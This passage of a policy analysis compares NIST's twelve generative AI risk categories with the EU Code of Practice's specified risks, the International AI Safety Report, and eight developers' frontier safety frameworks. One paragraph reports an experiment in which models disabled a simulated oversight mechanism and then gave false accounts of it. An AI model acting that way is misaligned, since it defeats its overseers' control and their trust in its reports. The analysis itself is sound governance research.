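| Counting rule | NIST's twelve covered by the four | The four covered by NIST's twelve |
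|---|---|---|
| Any verdict except "no match" | 4 of 12 (33%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| The other list contains the whole category | 0 of 12 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

The missing item in the upper right cell is loss of control, which has no category in the final NIST profile. NIST completely covers only one of the Code's risks, cyber offence. The 33% includes the third row, which matches radicalising content with manipulation and is the most debatable match in the table. If the two are treated as different problems, the figure falls to 25%.

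When the rest of the appendix is included, ten of NIST's twelve categories (83%) either match a specified risk or appear among the examples that providers must draw on. The two exceptions are Intellectual Property, and Value Chain and Component Integration, though a separate part of the Code deals with copyright. The 83% counts topics that providers have to consider, which is a much weaker requirement than having to test for them. Each of the ten also matches only in part, because NIST's categories include isolated and minor harms that could never be systemic.

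The list of extra risks a company identified for a particular model is the useful document for reusing its EU work. If that list is empty, the company's EU assessment will probably contain very little on eight of NIST's twelve categories.

### How the EU list got shorter

The specified list once had five entries, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) calls "selected" systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, large-scale harmful manipulation, loss of human oversight, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The drafters released it in response to a consultation that drew 354 submissions. They had treated the taxonomy as a major part of the Code from the start. Communia's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), a copy of the consultation form, has a separate section for comments on it.

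The discrimination entry covered models' own tendencies and excluded deliberate misuse. In its first example, organisations might widely use a model for high-stakes automated decisions and illegally discriminate against large numbers of people. In its second, developers might build many products on one model and carry its discriminatory patterns into all of them.

This entry had been removed by July 2025. The final text still lists discrimination as an example of a risk to fundamental rights and as a model propensity, so a provider must consider it but may decide that it isn't systemic for its model. If the entry had stayed, it would have matched NIST's Harmful Bias or Homogenization. The Code's list would then have had five risks instead of four and covered 5 of NIST's 12 categories (42%), while NIST would have covered 4 of the Code's 5 risks (80%).

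The final chapter doesn't explain the removal, but the criteria in the second draft suggest what the argument was probably about, because discrimination fits some of them well and others poorly.

The best argument for removing discrimination is that it fails the first legal condition. It is not specific to high-impact capabilities, since much simpler software can sort job applicants unfairly. It was also the only one of the five risks that the draft traced purely to a propensity. More capable models are generally better at hacking, but they aren't necessarily more biased. A weaker argument rests on another of the drafters' criteria, that providers should be able to assess the risk meaningfully. A model's developer often can't see how a bank or employer will use it, but the developer can at least run standard bias tests, and the draft allowed for risks that a provider could assess but not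 fix.

However, discrimination fits the third legal condition unusually well, because one biased model can pass its bias to many products and so spread harm across the value chain. Article 3(65) also names fundamental rights. The draft favoured risks that people had already shown could be assessed, and on that criterion discrimination arguably had a better claim than manipulation, which was kept. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still describes research into severe harm from manipulation as "nascent".

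Providers also have an incentive to omit discrimination from their assessments, because including it creates more work and possibly a reason to delay a release. Leaving the decision to them makes sense if only they know enough to make it, but probably few would choose the longer list.

The legal case for removal seems stronger the more central the first condition is to the definition. It doesn't establish whether discrimination matters less than the other four risks. The Commission still listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks in July 2026, when it described what providers of the most advanced models must address in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

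In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. It suggested that some of the Code's risk taxonomy might belong in official guidelines instead, but the final Code kept its appendix.

The number of commitments for providers of the most advanced models also fell, from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) and 10 in the final chapter. Much of this was reorganisation, so the numbers are a poor guide to how much work the Code requires.

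Some of the surviving risks got broader during drafting. The CBRN entry covered only weapons attacks in the second draft, and the drafters later added accidents. The manipulation entry originally required manipulation to be large-scale, but the final version also covers the targeting of "high-stakes decision-makers", who could be very few people. A crosswalk based on the second draft would therefore get other risks wrong besides discrimination.

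### Information Integrity and harmful manipulation

The eighth row of the table, which compares NIST's Information Integrity with the Code's harmful manipulation, is the hardest to judge. NIST's category mainly covers circulating content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, or leaves out uncertainty. The Code's is about what somebody does to other people's beliefs or behaviour. People often treat the two as the same risk, and both bring to mind fake videos in an election campaign.

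| Case | Information Integrity | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| A news site publishes AI summaries full of errors that nobody intended | Yes | No |
| A joker posts one faked picture of a flooded high street | Yes | No |
| A political group floods an election with faked recordings of candidates | Yes | Yes |
| Lobbyists use a chatbot to win over a minister in long private conversations, with accurate but carefully chosen facts | Doubtful | Yes |

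The first case does not meet the Code's definition because it involves no strategy. The second is intentional, in a sense, but does not target a large population or an important decision-maker. Both would come under "false content" if a provider considered them in its own search for risks, but neither would be likely to meet the legal test.

The verdict is partial overlap rather than "broader" because of the lobbying case. The Code evidently doesn't require a lie, since it lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as separate means, although someone could argue that true statements can't "distort" a belief. It also mentions influence over many turns of conversation and influence that people can't reasonably detect. NIST's category could cover the lobbying case if the chatbot hid some uncertainty, but not if everything it said was accurate and properly qualified.

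The difference affects testing. A watermark, the kind of measure behind many of NIST's Information Integrity actions, could help expose the faked recordings, but it would not help the minister, who already knows that the text comes from a chatbot.

Testing for manipulation means finding out whether a model changes people's minds. In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to a conversation with a model, either with or without explicit steering. Afterwards, the researchers measured both attitudes and behaviour. They assessed efficacy (how well the manipulation worked) and propensity (how readily the model attempted it). A good result in such a study would be almost no help in predicting how many errors the same model puts into news summaries.

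Harmful manipulation also falls under more than one NIST category. Radicalising propaganda belongs under Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content, while a campaign that exploited people's attachment to a chatbot would raise the problems covered by Human-AI Configuration. A reader starting from the EU Code would need to search all three tags to find the related NIST actions.

### What developers do about manipulation

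Developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the severe risks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added it to its framework with a "Critical Capability Level", its term for a capability threshold, for models whose manipulative abilities people could misuse (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had developed new evaluations for this, including studies with human participants.

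Google DeepMind's current threshold dates from April 2026. A model reaches it if its conversations with people could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" where the stakes are high, and if this would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially.

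This is narrower than the Code's harmful manipulation category. A campaign that misled a million people about something fairly minor could fit the Code's definition but fall far short of "severe scale". Google has also defined lower warning levels for CBRN and misalignment, where significant but less than severe harm is possible, but it has none for manipulation.

Google and the EU both list manipulation as a risk, but Google recommends only a moderate level of security against theft for a model that reaches its manipulation threshold, because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Speed is one of the six contributing characteristics in the EU appendix, so on Google's account manipulation lacks at least one of the features that make a systemic risk especially worrying.

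OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its list. The first version of its Preparedness Framework included persuasion as a category, with a "Critical" threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), doesn't include persuasion in its three tracked categories or its five "research categories" for less certain dangers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

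OpenAI's reason was that persuasion does not meet the framework's specific definition of severe harm. This argument has some merit, since harm from persuasion tends to be gradual and hard to attribute, and a company may learn more about it by watching for real influence campaigns than by setting a threshold in advance.

The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. He accepts that society has to provide much of the response to persuasive AI, but doesn't think that excuses the developer. His best evidence is the old Critical threshold, which described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Such a model would be extremely dangerous, he argues, and a ban on political campaigning wouldn't reveal whether OpenAI had built one. Fortune (2025) found safety experts split over the new framework as a whole. Some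 praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if persuasion is two separate risks. One is everyday influence campaigns, for which usage rules and investigations are sensible tools. The other is the extreme persuasive capability described in the old threshold, which a developer would have to test for, preferably before release. OpenAI's 2025 change removed both from its framework.

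OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026. It covers the Code's four specified risks, which are cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It serves as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires OpenAI to have, and it also covers the company's duties under California's law.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists the subjects of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's original safety framework: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Manipulation is not on the list, but Anthropic assesses it under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, along with the EU Code's other three specified risks. The Code has apparently led two companies to consider manipulation even though their own policies leave it out.

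Anyone mapping these documents should check their dates. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code with developers' frameworks, but it uses version 3.0 of Google's, and the newest version on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page is 3.1, from 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is older but still seems to be in force. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework, but it still applied version 2 in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December.

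Whether OpenAI covers manipulation therefore depends on which of its documents you read, so a crosswalk needs to name the document as well as the company. It should also record what the company commits to do in that document. The Code requires a provider's framework to include criteria for deciding when a systemic risk is acceptable. For OpenAI and Anthropic, those criteria are the closest thing to Google's manipulation threshold, and they are a better basis for comparison than the heading "harmful manipulation" alone.

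## Matching NIST's categories to the International AI Safety Report

The EU Code's list affects what companies have to test, whereas the International AI Safety Report's list only organises a review of evidence, so the report can include a risk without creating work for anyone. Its list still got shorter in 2026, and several NIST categories that had an obvious counterpart in the 2025 edition no longer have one.

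### The eight risks in the 2026 edition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort eight risks into three groups according to how the harm comes about:

- Malicious use, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- Malfunctions, where a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways: reliability challenges and loss of control.
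- Systemic risks, which result from wide use of highly capable AI across society and the economy: labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

The International AI Safety Report includes only "emerging" risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They don't have to be likely or severe, and the evidence for them can come from laboratory experiments or theory. NIST leaves out speculative risks from future systems, which largely explains why loss of control is on the report's list but not on NIST's.

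### How NIST sorted its own categories

In footnote 5 of its profile, NIST suggests one way to group the twelve categories. It based the groups partly on the interim edition of the Safety Report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The table shows NIST's grouping beside the risks that the interim edition put in the same groups.

| Group | NIST's categories | Risks in the interim edition |
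|---|---|---|
| Technical or model risks (malfunction) | Confabulation; Dangerous or Violent Recommendations; Data Privacy; Harmful Bias and Homogenization; Value Chain and Component Integration | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control |
| Misuse by humans (malicious use) | CBRN Information or Capabilities; Data Privacy; Human-AI Configuration; Information Integrity; Information Security; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation; cyber offence; dual-use science |
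| Ecosystem or societal risks (systemic) | Data Privacy; Environmental Impacts; Intellectual Property | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright |

Data Privacy mostly fits in all three groups. A model that reproduces someone's address from its training data is malfunctioning. A stalker who uses a model to work out who wrote an anonymous post is misusing it. Training on personal data without people's knowledge is a common industry practice, so calling it systemic makes some sense. The interim edition covers all of these problems under systemic risks. The systemic label fits less well under the 2026 definition, because the harm comes from how developers gather data and not from wide use of the finished model.

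Privacy fits several groups because NIST named the category after what is harmed, while the groups depend on how the harm happens. Intellectual Property also fits more than one group for the same reason, but NIST put it in only one. A model that accidentally reproduces a copyrighted article is malfunctioning, while a counterfeiter who uses a model to copy trademarked designs is misusing it. NIST seems to have followed the interim edition on copyright but not on privacy.

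Human-AI Configuration doesn't belong under misuse, which the footnote also calls "malicious use." A doctor who trusts a faulty summary, or a lonely person who grows attached to a chatbot, isn't acting maliciously. Elsewhere in the profile, NIST separates risks that come from human abuse and misuse from those that come from interactions between a person and a system. The interim edition doesn't support the placement either, since it discusses over-reliance on AI agents under loss of control, which it counts as a malfunction.

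The placement is probably left over from the wider definition in the April 2024 draft. The interim edition came out in May, so NIST must have added the reference after releasing the draft, presumably while still revising the category.

Two other placements fit only partly. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content is in the malfunction group, which suits a chatbot that recommends self-harm but not an extremist who uses one to write propaganda. Information Integrity is under misuse, although NIST's discussion also includes unintentional false content. Placing Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content under misuse is sounder. NIST AI 800-1, a separate draft guidance document on misuse, treats synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as current misuse harms and leaves bias and hallucination for other guidance.

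### The twelve categories compared

The footnote is a poor basis for matching NIST's categories to the 2026 edition, partly because of these placements and partly because the Safety Report has changed. The table below instead compares NIST's final definitions with the 2026 text. Each verdict describes the NIST category and follows the same rules as in the EU comparison.

| NIST category | Closest section in the 2026 edition | Verdict | Reason |
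|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN Information or Capabilities | Biological and chemical risks | Broader | Only NIST includes radiological and nuclear weapons |
| 2. Confabulation | Reliability challenges | Narrower | False output is one of several kinds of failure |
| 3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Partial overlap | Threatening fake images of a real person fit both; self-harm advice fits only NIST's |
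| 4. Data Privacy | Reliability challenges | Partial overlap (slight) | An AI agent that exposes a private image fits both; a deliberate effort to identify someone fits only NIST's |
| 5. Environmental Impacts | None | No match | No section is about energy use or ecosystems |
| 6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Reliability challenges | Partial overlap (slight) | Inaccurate, biased medical information fits both; an agent's failure to use a tool fits only the Safety Report's |
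| 7. Human-AI Configuration | Risks to human autonomy | Partial overlap | Over-reliance fits both; shunning a useful tool fits only NIST's |
| 8. Information Integrity | Influence and manipulation | Partial overlap | Disinformation fits both; accidental errors fit only NIST's |
| 9. Information Security | Cyberattacks | Broader | Both include attacks on AI systems; NIST adds phishing, which the Safety Report uses as an example of manipulation |
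| 10. Intellectual Property | None | No match | Cloned voices come close, but NIST's definition is about protected works and trade secrets |
| 11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Partial overlap | Non-consensual intimate images fit both; an explicit image that a model produces unprompted fits only NIST's |
| 12. Value Chain and Component Integration | None | No match | An unvetted component can cause a reliability failure but isn't one itself |

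The matches for privacy and bias are debatable. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as how far a system works as its developer or user intended, so almost any unwanted output could count as a reliability failure. They also say that the 2025 edition addressed privacy and bias and that the new one is narrower. For readers looking for a review of the evidence on privacy in the Safety Report, the privacy row is effectively "no match".

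| Counting rule | NIST's twelve covered by the eight | The eight covered by NIST's twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Any verdict except "no match" | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| The same, without the two slight overlaps | 7 of 12 (58%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| The other list contains the whole category | 1 of 12 (8%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

Loss of control and labour market impacts are the two sections with no NIST counterpart.

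### Confabulation and reliability

NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work. A language model predicts likely words from patterns in its training data, and a likely sentence can still be false. The category also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the model wrote earlier.

NIST's confabulation category is narrower than the Safety Report's reliability section, which covers hallucination as well as basic reasoning errors, failures on unfamiliar inputs, failures in using tools, and conflict or poor coordination between AI agents. A legal brief that cites a non-existent precedent fits both. An agent that sends a user's private image to an outside service fits only the reliability section, because it hasn't stated anything false.

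In NIST's definition, confabulation does harm by misleading someone, but an agent can do damage without misleading anyone. If a company asks an agent to tidy its files and it deletes the wrong folder, that is a reliability failure, yet none of NIST's twelve definitions describes it well. The profile has no general category for a system that does its job badly. This gap matters more now than in 2024 because companies use agents much more.

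The two categories also need different tests and remedies. Developers can reduce hallucinations by having a model look up information in a database before it answers, but this wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from deleting the folder. Researchers propose measures for agents such as monitoring how agents use tools and communicate with each other. According to Bengio and colleagues, hallucinations generally became less likely after the 2025 edition, but no combination of methods makes AI reliable enough for critical uses. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Their evidence predates December 2025, so such figures describe models that are at least a year old.

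In one laboratory experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Bengio and colleagues discuss this behaviour under loss of control. NIST's definition could include the false accounts, since it doesn't depend on why a statement is false, but a test of how often a model gets facts wrong would probably not detect this behaviour.

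The EU Code treats hallucination only as a source of risk. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks set no capability threshold for it, understandably, because hallucination is a failing rather than a dangerous ability.

### Human-AI Configuration and human autonomy

The Safety Report treats autonomy as people's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. AI could weaken autonomy by eroding people's skills, encouraging them to defer to a machine, making them emotionally dependent or degrading the information they rely on.

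| Case | Human-AI Configuration | Risks to human autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist accepts a wrong AI reading because checking it takes effort | Yes | Yes |
| A user becomes emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| An experienced radiologist refuses to use a tool that would catch more tumours | Yes | No |
| A voter who never uses AI forms opinions from error-filled AI articles | No | Yes |

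The two documents overlap a lot here, and the Safety Report gives much more evidence than NIST on what they share. NIST gives emotional entanglement a single sentence in its discussion. The Safety Report cites OpenAI data in which about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, and about 0.07% showed signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. It puts the second group at roughly 490,000 people a week, and at the same number of users the first would be about a million. These figures don't show that the chatbot caused the problems. Some studies of companion apps link heavy use to greater loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on dependence.

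The evidence on over-reliance is somewhat firmer. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when this took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted work. NIST's definition includes over-reliance but doesn't mention the loss of skill that may follow. A hospital that measured only how well its doctors worked with the tool could miss this loss.

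The Safety Report calls these risks systemic, but most of the evidence is about individuals. Bengio and colleagues describe as highly speculative the idea that effects on individuals could build up into wider social disruption. The focus on individuals helps organisations using the crosswalk, because they can apply the studies directly to their own staff or customers, whichever group is at risk.

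In the EU Code, the closest match to over-reliance and emotional dependence is public mental health, one of the examples that providers must consider. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no capability threshold for either, although Google does cover manipulation, which could exploit both.

### Harmful content and criminal activity

Two NIST categories correspond to the Safety Report's section on AI-generated content and criminal activity. That section mainly covers people who use fake content to harm individuals through fraud, blackmail, defamation or abuse. NIST defines these categories more by what the content is like.

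| Case | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils use an app to make a nude image of a classmate | No | Yes | Yes |
| A stalker sends a woman realistic images of her own murder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fraudster clones a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money | No | No | Yes |
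| A chatbot encourages a distressed user to self-harm | Yes | No | No |
| A group uses a model to write racist leaflets | Yes | No | No |

The two documents match most closely on sexual imagery. Both cover child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and both note that the non-consensual images mostly harm women. The Safety Report cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. But it warns that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited, partly because victims are often reluctant to report them.

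The voice-cloning case falls under NIST's Information Integrity, which covers fraudulent impersonation. The Safety Report groups it with sexual deepfakes because both use fake content against individuals, but the two harms need different protections. Better detection could stop the parents from sending money, but it would do much less for the classmate, since a nude image can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about child sexual abuse material. Some of the more promising measures for sexual imagery work before an image is made, such as removing sexual content from a model's training data.

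Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content is much more scattered. The Safety Report puts extremist messaging under influence and manipulation, and discusses chatbots' answers about suicide under human autonomy. One evaluation it cites tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions about suicide. All three consistently refused requests for dangerous instructions and answered very low-risk factual questions, but they differed on questions in between, such as the easiest way to buy a firearm in the US. An organisation looking for evidence on this NIST category therefore has to search at least three sections, and will find little about ordinary hate speech in any of them.

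The EU Code lists most of this content among its examples but doesn't specify it as a systemic risk, except where a campaign amounts to harmful manipulation. Developers mostly deal with it through usage policies, like those Zeng and colleagues compared, rather than their frontier safety frameworks.

### Labour market effects

Every edition of the Safety Report has a section on labour market impacts, but they aren't a NIST category. NIST mentions labour markets and "the creative economies" in its examples of risks that extend beyond a single organisation. In a footnote, it adds that few studies had looked at generative AI's effect on jobs, although some industry surveys suggested that employers and employees were thinking about it.

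None of NIST's twelve categories easily covers the International AI Safety Report's labour market risks. Suppose a publisher replaces its illustrators with an image generator trained entirely on licensed pictures. The illustrators lose their income, but nobody has infringed their copyright, so Intellectual Property doesn't apply. The crosswalk should mark labour market risks as "no match".

NIST most likely omitted effects on jobs because of its evidence rule, given what the footnote says. Another possible reason is that these effects are harder to classify as harm than, for example, child sexual abuse material, because AI that displaces one worker may also raise productivity and create work for someone else. A weaker explanation is that a single organisation can't do much about the national job market, since the same is true of carbon emissions and NIST has a category for environmental impacts.

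The evidence has grown since 2024, but it is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen among early-career workers but held steady or grown among older workers. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

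This evidence would arguably meet NIST's standard today, at least for harm to particular groups of workers. It is much weaker for mass unemployment, which depends on whether AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people. Economists disagree about whether it will. Labour effects aren't among the EU Code's four specified risks either, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no capability threshold for job losses.

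### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions

Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, gave thirteen risks a section of their own. The 2026 edition has eight.

| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
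| Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI research and development divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

The second International AI Safety Report dropped six of the first report's risk sections and added one on human autonomy. Four of the dropped sections, on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, had close NIST counterparts. A fifth, on market concentration and single points of failure, was also relevant to Value Chain and Component Integration, because NIST worries about many products reusing a small number of models.

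The ecosystem group in NIST's footnote consists of Data Privacy, Environmental Impacts and Intellectual Property. The Safety Report has dropped all three subjects from its systemic group, so the two groups, which overlapped considerably in 2024, now share no topics.

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, to focus on emerging risks, where the science is most uncertain and a careful review could help most. They also wanted to complement work on AI's broader effects, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They also cite the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which distinguished safety risks at the frontier from broader concerns such as fairness and privacy. The missing sections therefore don't mean that they found those harms had become less important.

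The new focus doesn't fully explain which sections survived, though. Tools for making sexual deepfakes are often free or cheap and require no technical skill, so this harm hardly depends on the most advanced models. Market concentration is more closely tied to those models, since very few companies can afford to build them. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister lists concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews, although the report has no risk section on it.

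A crosswalk to the Safety Report should therefore name the edition and check for updates. Two shorter "key updates" came out between the full editions, both under the title *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The October update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, still cites the February 2026 edition, alongside the UN panel's preliminary report of 1 July. The UN report is a sensible place to look next for evidence on the subjects the Safety Report has dropped.

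## Matching NIST's categories to developers' frontier safety frameworks

The Safety Report reviews the evidence on each of its risks, whereas a frontier safety framework commits the developer to act when a model reaches a capability threshold. These frameworks cover very few risks. The frameworks of eight large developers together match only four of NIST's twelve categories, and most individually match just two.

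### How a threshold works

OpenAI's approach to cyberattacks is a useful example because one of its models has already reached the highest threshold. OpenAI starts with a "threat model", a description of how an AI model could lead to severe harm, and uses it to decide which abilities would be dangerous. It sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Before a release, it runs automated tests and compares the results with warning scores it set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the results and may ask for more evidence, such as testing by outside experts.

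Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against its misuse and theft. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

A developer may still be able to release a model that reaches a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes whether a model has abilities that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards from whether it is safe enough to release, or to train further, with those safeguards in place.

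On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level and began requiring extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the evidence about Astra and partly because of a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

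An organisation that follows the NIST profile may decide to hold back a model, but NIST's categories don't specify a capability level at which it should do so.

Anthropic has loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and, separately, with measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to the industry measures unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay its own work in some situations, for example if it clearly leads the field and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

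### The domains in eight frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. The table below uses METR's December 2025 list for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, whose frameworks may have newer versions. For Google DeepMind, it uses the domains METR recorded for version 3.0, the version before the current one. The numbers in brackets refer to the closest NIST categories: CBRN Information or Capabilities (1), Harmful Bias or Homogenization (6), Information Integrity (8) and Information Security (9).

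| Developer | Framework, version and date | Domains with a NIST match | Domains without one | NIST categories matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (1) | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | 1 of 12 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical (1); cybersecurity (9) | AI self-improvement | 2 of 12 |
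| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN (1); cyber (9); harmful manipulation (8) | Machine learning research; misalignment | 3 of 12 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as listed in December 2025 | Chemical and biological (1); cybersecurity (9) | None | 2 of 12 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as listed in December 2025 | CBRN weapons (1); offensive cyber operations (9) | Advanced autonomy | 2 of 12 |
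| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as listed in December 2025 | CBRN weapons (1); offensive cyber operations (9) | Automated AI research | 2 of 12 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as listed in December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN (1) and cyber weapons (9) | Loss of control | 2 of 12 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, as listed in December 2025 | CBRN (1); cyber offence (9); persuasion and manipulation (8); unlawful discrimination at scale (6) | None | 4 of 12 |

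The NIST category is broader in nearly all of these matches, mainly because it sets no minimum severity. The exception is manipulation, which only partly overlaps with Information Integrity, for the same reasons as in the EU Code.

The share of a framework's own domains that match a NIST category varies much more. Every domain in Meta's and NVIDIA's frameworks has a match, but only one of Anthropic's three does.

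Copying an old comparison would produce mistakes, especially for Anthropic. METR lists CBRN weapons and cyber operations among the threats in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyberattacks.

METR compared twelve policies by checking each for nine elements and quoting the relevant passages. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven include protection of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, although testers who underestimate those abilities could fail to notice that the model has crossed a threshold.

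METR's list also shows that some threats appear in far more policies than others. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons and at least ten cover cyberattacks, but only two cover manipulation and two cover discrimination. None lists confabulation, privacy, environmental damage or intellectual property as a threat.

### Why the lists are short

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't claim that the omitted harms are unimportant. Many developers already have general risk policies, it explains, and frameworks add scrutiny for a few risks that ordinary methods may not handle. It considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features:

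- Heightened marginal risk: the model makes harm more likely than existing tools, such as search engines, already do.
- Severity and scale: the harm could be severe and widespread.
- Credibility: there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if the event is unlikely.
- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could be instant, or impossible to undo.

Support is growing for treating CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as risks of this kind. In June 2025, every Forum member's framework covered at least two of the three.

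The Forum adds that governments around the world generally recognise these risks, whereas views of other AI risks may vary by culture. This is a reasonable argument for leaving out hateful content, since countries set different limits on it, but a poor one for leaving out child sexual abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere.

OpenAI has a similar rule, which requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The requirement that a risk be measurable is the main addition, and it can exclude very serious risks. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings. It lists nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for further research.

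Severity is probably the criterion that excludes the most NIST harms, but developers define it very differently.

| Document | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|
| NIST profile | No minimum in most definitions |
| Frontier Model Forum's report | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
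| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats, destabilised global systems or similarly extreme harm |

A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count as severe under the document OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, but those deaths alone would not meet the definition of "severe" in its Preparedness Framework.

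### Two categories that fail the test

Confabulation and Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content are both missing from the eight frameworks. They fail the Forum's test to different degrees.

| Feature | Confabulation | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content |
|---|---|---|
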